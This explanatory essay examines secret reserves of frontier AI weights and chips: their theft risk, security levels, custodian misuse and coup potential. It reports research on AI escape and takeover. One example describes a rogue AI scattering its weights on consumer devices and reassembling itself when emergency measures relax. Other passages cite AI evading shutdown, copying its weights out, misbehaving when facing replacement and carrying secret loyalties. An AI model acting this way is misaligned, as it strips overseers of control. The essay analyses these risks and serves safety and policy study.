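# Hidden AI reserves as a source of risk

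## What is a hidden AI reserve, and why would anyone keep one?

A hidden AI reserve is a store of frontier AI models (the most capable of the day), the hardware to run them, or both, whose existence, location or contents its keepers conceal from those who would normally oversee it. It would serve as insurance. If an AI system escaped its operators' control, or a rival state suddenly pulled far ahead, people would still have a capable AI that neither the escaped system nor the rival had touched. This gives people who study AI safety some reason to want such a store, though those who work on arms control also have some reason to fear it. No government or company has publicly confirmed keeping one, so most of what anyone can say about the dangers comes from related subjects, such as how developers guard their models, how inspectors might count chips, and how states have managed nuclear and biological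 stockpiles.

### Weights and chips

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that hold the model's abilities. During training, a developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its output. For a frontier model, this occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model is a much smaller job, because the chips only have to load the fixed weights and compute answers from them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without having trained it and without the developer knowing.

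"Compute" usually means those chips together with their power and cooling, and it is far bulkier than weights. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. An H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws roughly a kilowatt. Ten thousand of them draw about 10 megawatts, near the average demand of eight thousand American homes, and they need a hall, a high-capacity grid connection and a way to remove the heat.

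An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running one copy of the trillion-weight model takes at least 13 chips, and in practice two servers of eight chips each. The two servers would draw something like 16 kilowatts and fit in a back room. They could serve a small team but not do the work of a large workforce. By comparison, 10,000 chips could run 625 copies side by side. The difficulty of hiding a reserve therefore depends a good deal on its purpose, because a stored model fits in a drawer, while using it against a powerful opponent may take a data centre.

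Reserves also differ in whether their owners update them. A frozen reserve stays as it was when its owners sealed it, so at the present pace of AI progress it quickly falls behind the frontier. A refreshed reserve keeps up, but it needs regular deliveries of newer models and chips, and more people know how to access it.

### What is secret, and from whom

The owner of a reserve can hide its existence, its location or its contents, and can keep some of these secret while disclosing others. Navies that operate ballistic-missile submarines disclose that the boats exist and roughly what they carry, but hide where they are. A company could do the reverse with its AI models, disclosing where it stores them but not which models are there. Hiding a reserve's existence is the most drastic choice, because outsiders then can't ask where it is or what it contains.

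Who the reserve is hidden from matters just as much. Firms ordinarily keep some things from the public, such as the floor plans of their data centres, and militaries commonly keep secrets from rival states. Hiding a reserve from a regulator is different because it prevents the regulator from checking on the custodians, the people or bodies able to open, move or switch on the reserve.

A hostile AI system differs from the others on the list because it might read anything stored on a networked computer, and it may have learned a good deal before it escaped. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper with funding from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that developers now train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour and on their public discussions of how to counter it, which the paper compares to giving an adversary one's war plans.

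If that is right, it is hard to tell one of the four audiences about a reserve without risking that the others find out. A regulator would keep its register of reserves on a computer, and an AI system that broke into the register would learn whatever the regulator knew. So anyone who wants to hide a reserve from a hostile AI has an argument for telling almost nobody. Someone whose real aim was to avoid the regulator could make the same argument.

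### Recovering from a loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found that some definitions leave room for recovery while others nearly rule it out. They propose three degrees: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A reserve is useful only in the bounded case, because operators can handle a deviation with ordinary tools and nobody would be left to use a reserve after an extinction.

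*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) gathers evidence from experiments and deployed products that AI systems can get around shutdown mechanisms, conceal their actions and copy their weights to outside servers. The paper sets out five warning levels above normal operation. At the highest, corrective measures have failed, harm is widespread and few ways of containing the system remain. The behaviours it lists are warning signs that fall well short of an escape on that scale, but an escape would require them.

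According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), people would then first have to contain the system by disabling what it needs to run: data centres, networks, robots, factories and, in the extreme, electric power. Containment stops the damage but doesn't remove its cause, so they would have to neutralise the system itself before restoring power or networks, or the crisis would start again.

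Gruetzemacher gives an example of how hard this could be, in which a rogue AI splits its weights into pieces and hides them on consumer devices around the world, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that people are relaxing their emergency measures, the program issues a prewritten prompt that reassembles the AI across the network, now with the lessons of its failed attempt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly describes an AI confined to data centres as fairly straightforward to shut down, and much harder once it has spread across personal computers.

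A reserve could help here, although Gruetzemacher does not propose one. Searching a vast number of devices for the scattered pieces of an adaptive opponent seems like a job for a capable AI. But containment would have switched off many of the machines that run capable AI, and the rest would be under suspicion. A reserve that had never been connected to the network would avoid both problems.

The value of such a reserve also depends on what else people could do. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach, and found all of them doubtful.

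The most violent option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one burst produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take some 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Buildings also weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it by a factor of ten, and large computing facilities may be better shielded than most buildings. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the detonations for a first strike. The pulse would also cripple the computers and power grids that people might need for the rest of the fight, while an AI with shielded machines or backups would recover.

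The internet's redundancy makes it hard to shut down. The large backbone networks could stop advertising routes to one another, but most of these networks are probably outside the United States. The 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, are an easier target because nine of the 12 organisations that run them have American headquarters. But stored copies of their data would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI can use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer thinks that physically disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would remain. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

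The remaining option is to fight AI with AI. Vermeer considers "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would deprive the rogue AI of computing power wherever it spread, and a "hunter-killer" AI that would find and delete it. A hunter-killer would need advanced hacking skills, the ability to beat an adaptive opponent, and obedience to people. Vermeer suspects that the last two may be incompatible, because a system with the freedom it needs to win may be too hard to control. He does see a possible advantage in computing power, since the hunter-killer could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to scrounge from devices it had broken into. He rates AI tools as more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but still calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher, one of the paper's peer reviewers, would use them after containment, because they cannot quickly cut off what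 a rogue AI depends on.

The advantage Vermeer describes exists only if people still control the data centres, and can trust them, when the crisis comes. That is the best argument for setting some of their computing power aside beforehand, though Vermeer does not suggest keeping a reserve, let alone hiding one. His conclusions favour preventing the crisis and planning the response with partners in advance, and joint planning is hard to reconcile with keeping a reserve secret from those partners.

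A model kept in reserve might not need to match the escaped one to be useful. *Preventing AI's from Taking Over the World*, a draft essay on how to limit the damage after an AI has taken over a laboratory, describes a scenario in which a second laboratory is two months behind and has an "aligned" AI, one that pursues the aims people intend. That AI could search the leading system's records from three months ago for signs of a secret deployment. A frozen reserve might do the same kind of work, but only if it is aligned too. A model sealed away before the escape may share the escaped model's fault, especially if the same developer trained both by the same methods, and the custodians might have no way of telling.

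Locking up a reserve without hiding it may not be enough, because an AI system that wanted to keep its position would have every reason to look for whatever could dislodge it. Gruetzemacher expects the most entrenched kind of rogue AI to prepare countermeasures in advance. Disconnecting a reserve from the network stops attacks through the network, but not bribery, blackmail, a forged order or an attack on the building's power supply. All of these are harder if the attacker cannot find the reserve.

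Whether the *existence* of the store should also be secret is less clear. Gruetzemacher argues that credible preparations could deter an AI system by making it more uncertain about its chances of a takeover. That favours announcing a reserve and hiding only its location. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* is sceptical of deterrence here, because deterrence depends on an adversary that weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and an uncontrolled AI may do neither. This objection is stronger against threats of retaliation than against Gruetzemacher's argument, since a system that doesn't fear punishment could still hold back from a plan it estimates will probably fail.

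### Insurance against a rival

The second motive is fear of rival states, not of AI systems escaping. A state might want a reserve in case a rival attempted a breakout, which is a quick move from apparent compliance with a limit to a capability the limit forbids. It might also want one in case its own data centres were sabotaged. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called "mutually assured AI malfunction". *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises this as a situation in which rivals would answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Large, well-known data centres would be the obvious targets, so a state that expected sabotage would have a reason to keep weights and chips somewhere else.

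Several analysts at RAND have proposed ways to make AI rivalry between states more stable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how an AI project could secure itself against overt sabotage by a state, and gives a data centre in a bunker as an example. None of these papers calls for a hidden reserve. Going from resilience to a concealed reserve is an inference, though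 a short one, because in nuclear strategy a force that can survive a first strike makes that strike less tempting.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI models go out of date. A missile is still about as dangerous after two years at sea, but a two-year-old model might be hopeless against a rival's newest. The two also differ in what an attack would destroy. A saboteur couldn't easily destroy a model's weights, since copies could be kept on a few drives in a few safes, but chips would be scarce after an attack. A reserve against breakout would therefore need a large stock of chips and regularly updated models, which would make it harder to conceal. A rival that discovered it might well conclude that its owner was preparing a breakout.

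### What exists in public view

Developers hold models that outsiders cannot use. Some run only inside the company, some await release, and others have been withheld. Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights. In *On model weight preservation*, a debate about that commitment, one commenter wanted dangerous models stored offline like smallpox samples, encrypted and under heavy stone, so that people could still study them. A reserve would contain the same kinds of models, but as far as the public record shows, nobody has set any aside for an emergency, with the chips to run them and a team that knows what to do.

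There seems to be no published proposal for a hidden reserve either, though the idea has no settled name and a proposal could easily exist under a different one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* comes closest. It urges the United States to begin preparing dedicated teams and "prepositioning resources" in case a malicious AI falls outside human control, and adds that legislation will have to support this. It does not say whether the resources should include weights or chips, or whether anyone should hide them. *AI Takeover Failsafes*, an informal online table, lists 16 ways of stopping an AI takeover, and the closest to a reserve is a set of off-grid refuges for people, with no electronics. The draft essay on laboratory takeovers does not mention a hidden reserve. The lack of published proposals is only weak evidence that nobody is planning a reserve, because anyone seriously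 planning one would have good reason not to publish the plan.

### Four charges

The case for a reserve, then, rests on plausible reasoning about emergencies that have not happened. The case against it consists of four charges.

One risk of a hidden reserve is theft. The reserve is an extra copy of some of the most valuable files in the world, and fewer people may be guarding it because it is secret.

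Another risk is that custodians who can switch on a frontier model in an emergency could also do so without authority, or in good faith but too early because of a false alarm.

Hidden reserves are open to the charge that they are cover for secret development, because a concealed data centre holding frontier model weights looks much the same from outside whether its owners leave it idle or use it to build a stronger system. A covert capability programme, meaning secret work to build or improve AI systems, could be passed off as a reserve.

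The last charge against hidden reserves is that they damage disclosure rules and international agreements. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats knowing where the high-end chips are as part of keeping AI secure, and any agreement to limit AI would rely on similar declarations. Completeness is the hardest part of a declaration for inspectors to establish. An undeclared reserve makes a state's declaration incomplete, however good the motive, and a state that knows it has left something out has reason to suspect that others have too.

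## Does hiding a reserve make theft more or less likely?

Weights are worth stealing because the thief gets a finished model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief also needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), but RAND thinks this is harder to protect than the weights, and that someone might infer it from the weights. A thief with both can ignore the developer's restrictions on the model's use.

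Keeping a hidden reserve almost always makes theft more likely than keeping no reserve, because it gives a thief one more copy of the weights to find. But hiding the reserve may make theft less likely than keeping it at a known address. The size of both effects depends on who wants the weights and how well the owner guards them.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It then drew up five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

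| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, central management of encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
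| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

The specialists mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies.

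The study also lists 38 routes to a model's weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Eight are probably beyond the first three classes of attacker but open to states. One route, finding "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", bears directly on reserves. RAND warns that such a copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security and advises developers to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems.

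The few known leaks fit that warning. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with outside researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a Mistral model. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer, because outsiders already had copies.

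### How well developers guard weights today

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report independently, according to its account in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes a similar judgement from Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, who said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to the Greek news site Newsit, in *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI replied that it prioritises security and has many layers of protection, while Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats.

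*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's *Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic designs its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop these attackers yet.

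The company also expects the job to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. A reserve in another building would do the same. The company's other reason is that AI helps attackers faster than it helps defenders. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the company's September review of misuse, relays its warning that a single hacker with AI tools can now mount attacks that once took a state-backed group. If so, RAND's classes are shifting, and a site that could keep out criminals in 2024 may not keep them out now.

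Arnold (2025) points out in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. Anyone who wanted a reserve that could run a frontier model soon would therefore have to use a building that falls short of SL5. Storing the weights without running them is easier, at least for a state. RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes protection equal to what the United States requires for its most sensitive secrets, and governments already have vaults for such secrets.

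### Taking the weights offline

The best argument that a reserve can be safe is that it doesn't have to serve customers. RAND assumed that developers need their models online, and counted this among the main obstacles to isolating them. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that stronger protection would require cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting staff access, which could slow the development of new models. The owner of a frozen reserve would lose nothing by doing either. RAND recommends completely isolated storage at SL5 for all weights that are not in production use.

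Developers already do some of this. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* story from July 2025, reports that OpenAI moved much of its technology onto systems with no internet connection, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and barred its systems from connecting to the internet without specific approval. OpenAI also limited knowledge of new projects to small groups of staff, who had to check that a colleague belonged to the group before discussing the work in a shared office.

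Isolation also prevents distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains another model on them to copy its abilities, because an isolated model answers no questions. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to actors linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Qubit, and describes them as the largest illicit distillation campaign against Claude so far. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one distillation case involved its strongest class of models. Isolation protects only models that the developer has withdrawn or never released, because a rival can distil any copy that is still in service.

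Better defences against distillation could make model weights a more attractive target for theft. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasons that as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder, thieves have more reason to go after the weights themselves. A model that outsiders cannot query at all is the extreme case, because they can get its abilities only by stealing it or training an equal.

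Offline storage also leaves many routes to theft open. Four of RAND's nine groups, containing 18 of the 38 routes, hardly depend on an ordinary network connection: physical access, tampering with supplies, recruiting or coercing people, and technical methods such as eavesdropping on a machine's electrical emissions or getting malicious software onto an isolated network. RAND's specialists disagreed most about these four groups and little about ordinary hacking. An owner who takes weights offline therefore trades risks that specialists understand fairly well for others that they find hard to estimate.

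The size of a model's files protects it more against theft over a network than against theft in person. If hardware limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to transfer out, which gives the security team time to notice. Somebody beside the machine with a fast portable drive could copy it in under 20 minutes. RAND's SL5 therefore calls for rules that prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

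Refreshing a reserve makes it harder to keep isolated, because each new model has to be brought in on equipment that could be compromised. The Stuxnet malware reached isolated machines in Iran's nuclear programme on removable drives. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into. A frozen reserve avoids this danger, and its model also becomes less useful to a thief as it ages.

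### What secrecy adds, and what it costs

All of the measures above work whether or not anyone knows that the reserve exists. Secrecy adds protection because a spy service that wants to bribe a guard, place a candidate in a job or tamper with a shipment has to know which guard, job or shipment matters. RAND recommends a limited form of secrecy at SL4, where an organisation treats sensitive details of its security system as restricted information. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights, including approval by two people and limits on outgoing traffic, but similarly redacts its caveats about six of them.

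Security engineers generally warn against relying on a hidden location for protection. An old rule of cryptography is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Hiding a reserve is useful as an extra layer of security, but one person can reveal its location immediately and permanently. Hiding the reserve again would then require moving it, whereas a leaked password can be replaced in minutes.

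Hiding a place can also conflict with guarding it. SL5 calls for frequent inspections, supervision of everyone who comes in, and more guards than SL4. Armed guards and inspectors attract attention to a warehouse, but it is easier to rob without them. A military base avoids the conflict because it already has guards and nobody expects to be told what is inside, but most companies have no comparable site.

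The larger drawback is the loss of outside checks. RAND's SL2 already includes mandatory external reviews and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. SL3 adds test attacks by an elite external team with access to the system's design and code. A state could bring in testers with security clearances. A company hiding a reserve from its own government would have trouble finding qualified people it could safely tell, so it might not even reach SL2 by RAND's standards.

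Arnold argues that transparency alone cannot protect frontier AI and that companies should treat their laboratories as strategic national assets. He is calling for military-grade protection rather than secrecy, and he has written at length on the harms of excessive government secrecy. A laboratory can have guards, vetted staff and isolated networks while its government knows exactly where it is.

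### How the number of sites changes the odds

Nobody has measured how likely it is that someone will steal weights from a given site in a given year. An invented figure can still show how the risk adds up. Suppose the yearly chance of a breach is *p*, the same at every site, and that breaches are independent of one another. The chance of at least one breach among *n* sites over *t* years is then

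1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*).

The table gives the results over five years, first for a yearly chance of 2% and then assuming that hiding the sites halves that chance.

| Sites | Known sites, 2% a year | Hidden sites, 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 26% | 14% |
| 5 | 40% | 22% |

A thief needs to breach only one site, because each holds a full copy of the weights. Three hidden sites are therefore riskier than one known site, even though each is half as likely to be breached. To break even, hiding would have to cut the yearly chance of theft at each of the three sites by about two-thirds, from 2% to 0.67%. With five sites, it would have to cut it by four-fifths. An owner has a reason to accept some of this extra risk, because several sites are harder for a saboteur to destroy than one.

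The table leaves out the developer's own copy, which normally stays in use. If a thief has a 2% yearly chance of stealing that copy, adding one hidden site at 1% raises the five-year chance of theft from 9.6% to 14%. If the developer's copy is much less secure, at 5% a year, and the hidden one is well isolated, at 0.5%, the chance rises only from 22.6% to 24.5%. For now, this is a good argument that a well-isolated reserve adds little to the risk of theft, since the leading developers are at about SL3 and a capable state would probably target the copies in use instead. The argument weakens as developers improve their security, and it fails for a model that the developer has withdrawn or deleted, because the reserve may be the only copy left to steal.

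The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Sites run by one owner are likely to share software, suppliers and procedures, so a method that works at one may work at the rest. An insider who knows every location is a bigger problem. If there were a 1% chance each year that such a person betrayed them all, the chance of theft over five years would be 4.9% with either one site or ten, even if the sites were perfectly hidden from everyone else. RAND's specialists generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. More sites need more staff, which makes that limit harder to keep.

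Shared causes do not always raise the total risk. If a shared insider were the only danger, three sites would be no riskier than one, because the same betrayal would open all three. For known sites at 2% a year, the true figure would therefore lie between the 9.6% for one site and the 26% for three, as long as the 2% already included the insider. Shared causes most affect the estimated benefit of hiding, because concealment does nothing against people who know the location. To halve the total yearly chance of theft, hiding would have to cut the danger from outsiders by much more than half.

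Encryption may matter more than the number of sites. A thief who takes an encrypted drive also needs the key. Developers find this protection hard to use for a model in service, because the chips normally work on decrypted weights. RAND's specialists hoped that "confidential computing", which protects data even during processing, would help. The owner of a reserve needs to decrypt the weights only when opening it. Until then, the owner can split the key into five shares, any three of which restore it. If each share has an independent 2% yearly chance of theft, the chance that a thief collects three within five years is about 0.8%, and the thief would still need a drive. But three people with shares must be alive and within reach in an emergency. If three shares are lost, the reserve is lost too, because RAND's SL5 rules out any other way to recover a key.

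### Thefts that nobody notices or reports

Someone who steals a file by copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner finds out only if a log, a camera or a person reveals the theft. RAND notes that advanced intruders typically stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The short list of known thefts of model weights is therefore weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

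There is at least one claim of an unreported theft. TIME's *Exclusive Report* covers a 2025 study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. In interviews with officials and data-centre operators, the brothers learned that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data centre. They did not name the company, and it is unclear from the account whether the stolen material included weights, so the claim is hard to assess.

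Outsiders sometimes notice security problems that an owner has missed. In April 2026 Anthropic received a tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks before the tip, and that for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody had taken any weights. Such a tip is much less likely for a hidden reserve, which has no customers, few suppliers and nobody outside who would recognise something odd.

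The owner of a reserve can make up for some of this. An isolated room that people enter twice a year has so little activity that an unexpected visit stands out, unlike an extra login at a busy company. Tamper-evident seals and cameras are cheap, but they help only if someone other than the thief checks them, which is a problem when the same few custodians guard and inspect the reserve.

Even an owner who discovers a theft may keep quiet, because reporting it would reveal the reserve. A legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June counts the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A rule built on that definition would work poorly for a reserve the regulator didn't know about. Those who could prepare for the thief's next move, including other developers and foreign governments, would learn of the theft only when someone used the model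 against them.

### The Shadow Brokers

The closest precedent for the theft of a secret digital stockpile comes from the US National Security Agency, which had collected exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in widely used software. The agency had kept some of the flaws secret from the manufacturers so it could keep using them. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had the agency's tools and tried to auction them. In April 2017 it published a set that included EternalBlue, which could take over computers running Microsoft Windows.

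Two attacks that spread with the help of EternalBlue followed within about ten weeks. In May 2017, WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It reached 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. In June, NotPetya destroyed data and cost organisations an estimated $10 billion or more. RAND uses both attacks to illustrate the danger of flaws in widely used software.

Several features of this case also apply to a hidden reserve. The agency was among the most security-conscious organisations in the world, yet it lost the material. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, which suggests that the thief had held them for about three years before the public heard of the theft. In November 2017 the *New York Times* reported that investigators still didn't know whether the agency had suffered a hack, an insider's leak or both. Hospitals, factories and shipping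 companies suffered most of the damage, though they had never known of the stockpile and had no say in whether the agency should keep it.

Stolen weights also differ from a stolen exploit in the hardware they need. An exploit is a small program that runs on any laptop, while the trillion-weight model described earlier needs at least two servers. This rules out a teenager working at home, but not a criminal group that can afford to rent servers or a large state that already has plenty of chips. Stolen weights are therefore less likely to cause a sudden worldwide outbreak like WannaCry. The worse danger is that a capable state steals them and uses them secretly.

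Stolen exploits also differ from stolen weights in that vendors can patch the underlying flaws. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind EternalBlue in March 2017, a month before the leak, and the victims were mostly organisations that had not installed it. No update can disable a stolen model, although its developer may be able to warn likely targets or fix particular software flaws that the model could find.

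The agency's hackers used their exploits in operations, which spread copies to many machines and people. Custodians could lock a frozen reserve away and never touch it, which ought to make it safer than the agency's stock. A reserve would lose part of this advantage if its owner refreshed, tested and rehearsed with it, but one that nobody ever tested might not work when needed.

### Keeping or destroying dangerous weights

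The surest way to prevent the theft of a model's weights is to delete them, but Anthropic has chosen to keep the weights of most of its models. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave several reasons: some users value particular models, researchers may want to study old ones, models may have interests of their own, and some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

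One objection is that a model dangerous enough to need a vault should not exist at all. This objection grows stronger the longer the model is kept, because the chance of a breach accumulates. If one site has a constant 2% chance of a breach each year, it has a 33% chance of a breach over 20 years and a 64% chance over 50. Old models lose much of their value to a thief, so a breach in later years matters less for most of them. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon may stay dangerous long after better models exist, because the weapon does not go out of date.

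People who want to keep dangerous weights can argue that deletion is permanent and that researchers may need the model later, for instance to find out why it deceived its operators or to test a defence against a similar one. A developer that kept its training data, code and chips could train a replacement, but this would be expensive, would not produce exactly the same model, and would take too long in an emergency. The case for deletion is therefore strongest for models that would be no use in a crisis, and weakest for the general-purpose models that a reserve would most likely contain.

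The commenter in *On model weight preservation* took smallpox as a model for storing dangerous AI, and people have had the same dispute about smallpox for decades. After doctors eradicated the disease, governments agreed to confine the remaining virus to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and they have repeatedly put off destroying it so that research could continue. In 2014, workers clearing out a storage room on a government campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Nobody had hidden the vials on purpose, but they were missing from the records, so a vote to destroy the official stocks would not have affected them.

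A hidden reserve could go missing from the records much more easily than an open one, because its owner keeps few records. If a developer later decided that a model was too dangerous to keep, it would have to remember every site and trust every custodian to delete their copy. Encryption simplifies this, since deleting every copy of the key makes all the encrypted copies of the weights useless at once. But the developer could be sure only about the copies it had encrypted, and nobody outside could confirm that it had deleted every copy of the key.

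## Could its custodians use it without authority?

Unlike an outside thief, custodians already know where a reserve is and how to open it. The plan may also require them to switch it on in an emergency without waiting for permission. The owner therefore has to trust them not to misuse their access.

Unauthorised use can mean that a custodian breaks the owner's rules, or that the owner follows its own rules but breaks the law. Internal locks and procedures help only against the first. If a company hides a reserve from its government, nobody above the company's leaders can refuse them permission to use it, and it is unclear whose authority they would need.

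### The always/never problem

Nuclear commanders have faced a similar difficulty since the 1950s. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the "always/never" dilemma: a weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without such an order. Scott Sagan, another scholar of nuclear command, wrote that the military had "been asked to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Feaver and Geers, explains that many measures that serve one requirement weaken the other. A coded lock on a warhead that stops a rogue officer also stops a loyal one whose superiors died before they could send the code.

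The American answer was pre-delegation, in which the president authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. From Eisenhower's presidency to Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held this authority. One plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had died or nobody could find him. In 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan to allow a response against only one of the two countries.

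Pre-delegation works only if the commander has everything needed to give a valid launch order. Locks that need a code from Washington therefore cannot restrain him, and he can make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him. Feaver and Geers say the arrangement depends on the commander's complete integrity. Even an officer who believes he is loyal may interpret his instructions too broadly. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the US bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

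A hidden reserve has a worse version of this problem. Nuclear war planners treated the loss of the president as one possibility among several, but a reserve exists mainly for that kind of collapse. The networks may be down, officials may be out of reach, and an escaped AI system may have forged any order that does arrive. Custodians would be of little use in those conditions unless they could act alone. A president who regains contact with a commander can also take back the delegated authority, although Feaver and Geers expect this to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. Officials who had never heard of a reserve could not try to take back authority from its custodians.

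The owner of a reserve has more freedom to favour "never" than the owner of a nuclear force. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* points out that weapons with strong safeguards and no link to the command network are more likely to be lost in a crisis, and a nuclear force that might fail to fire could tempt an enemy to strike first. If a reserve fails to open, people are roughly where they would have been without one, unless they neglected other preparations because they were counting on it. Giving up some reliability for tighter control therefore makes more sense for a reserve than for a missile. Delegating authority early also carries risks. Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states which let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make the crisis less stable.

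### What a coup would need

The gravest misuse would be an attempt to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on other people. A coup needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to go along with it, and any of them can refuse or warn others. AI systems that did their work would remove this obstacle. The study assumes systems far more capable than those of early 2025, better than top human experts at weapons development, hacking and strategic planning.

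Forethought describes three ways such systems could concentrate power. Armies and ministries might replace their staff with AI that openly obeys one leader. Developers might build systems with a secret loyalty, which appear to serve an institution but work for somebody else. Or a few people might gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. The first two are most dangerous once governments or armies rely on the systems. A hidden reserve most resembles exclusive access, which is dangerous even before then.

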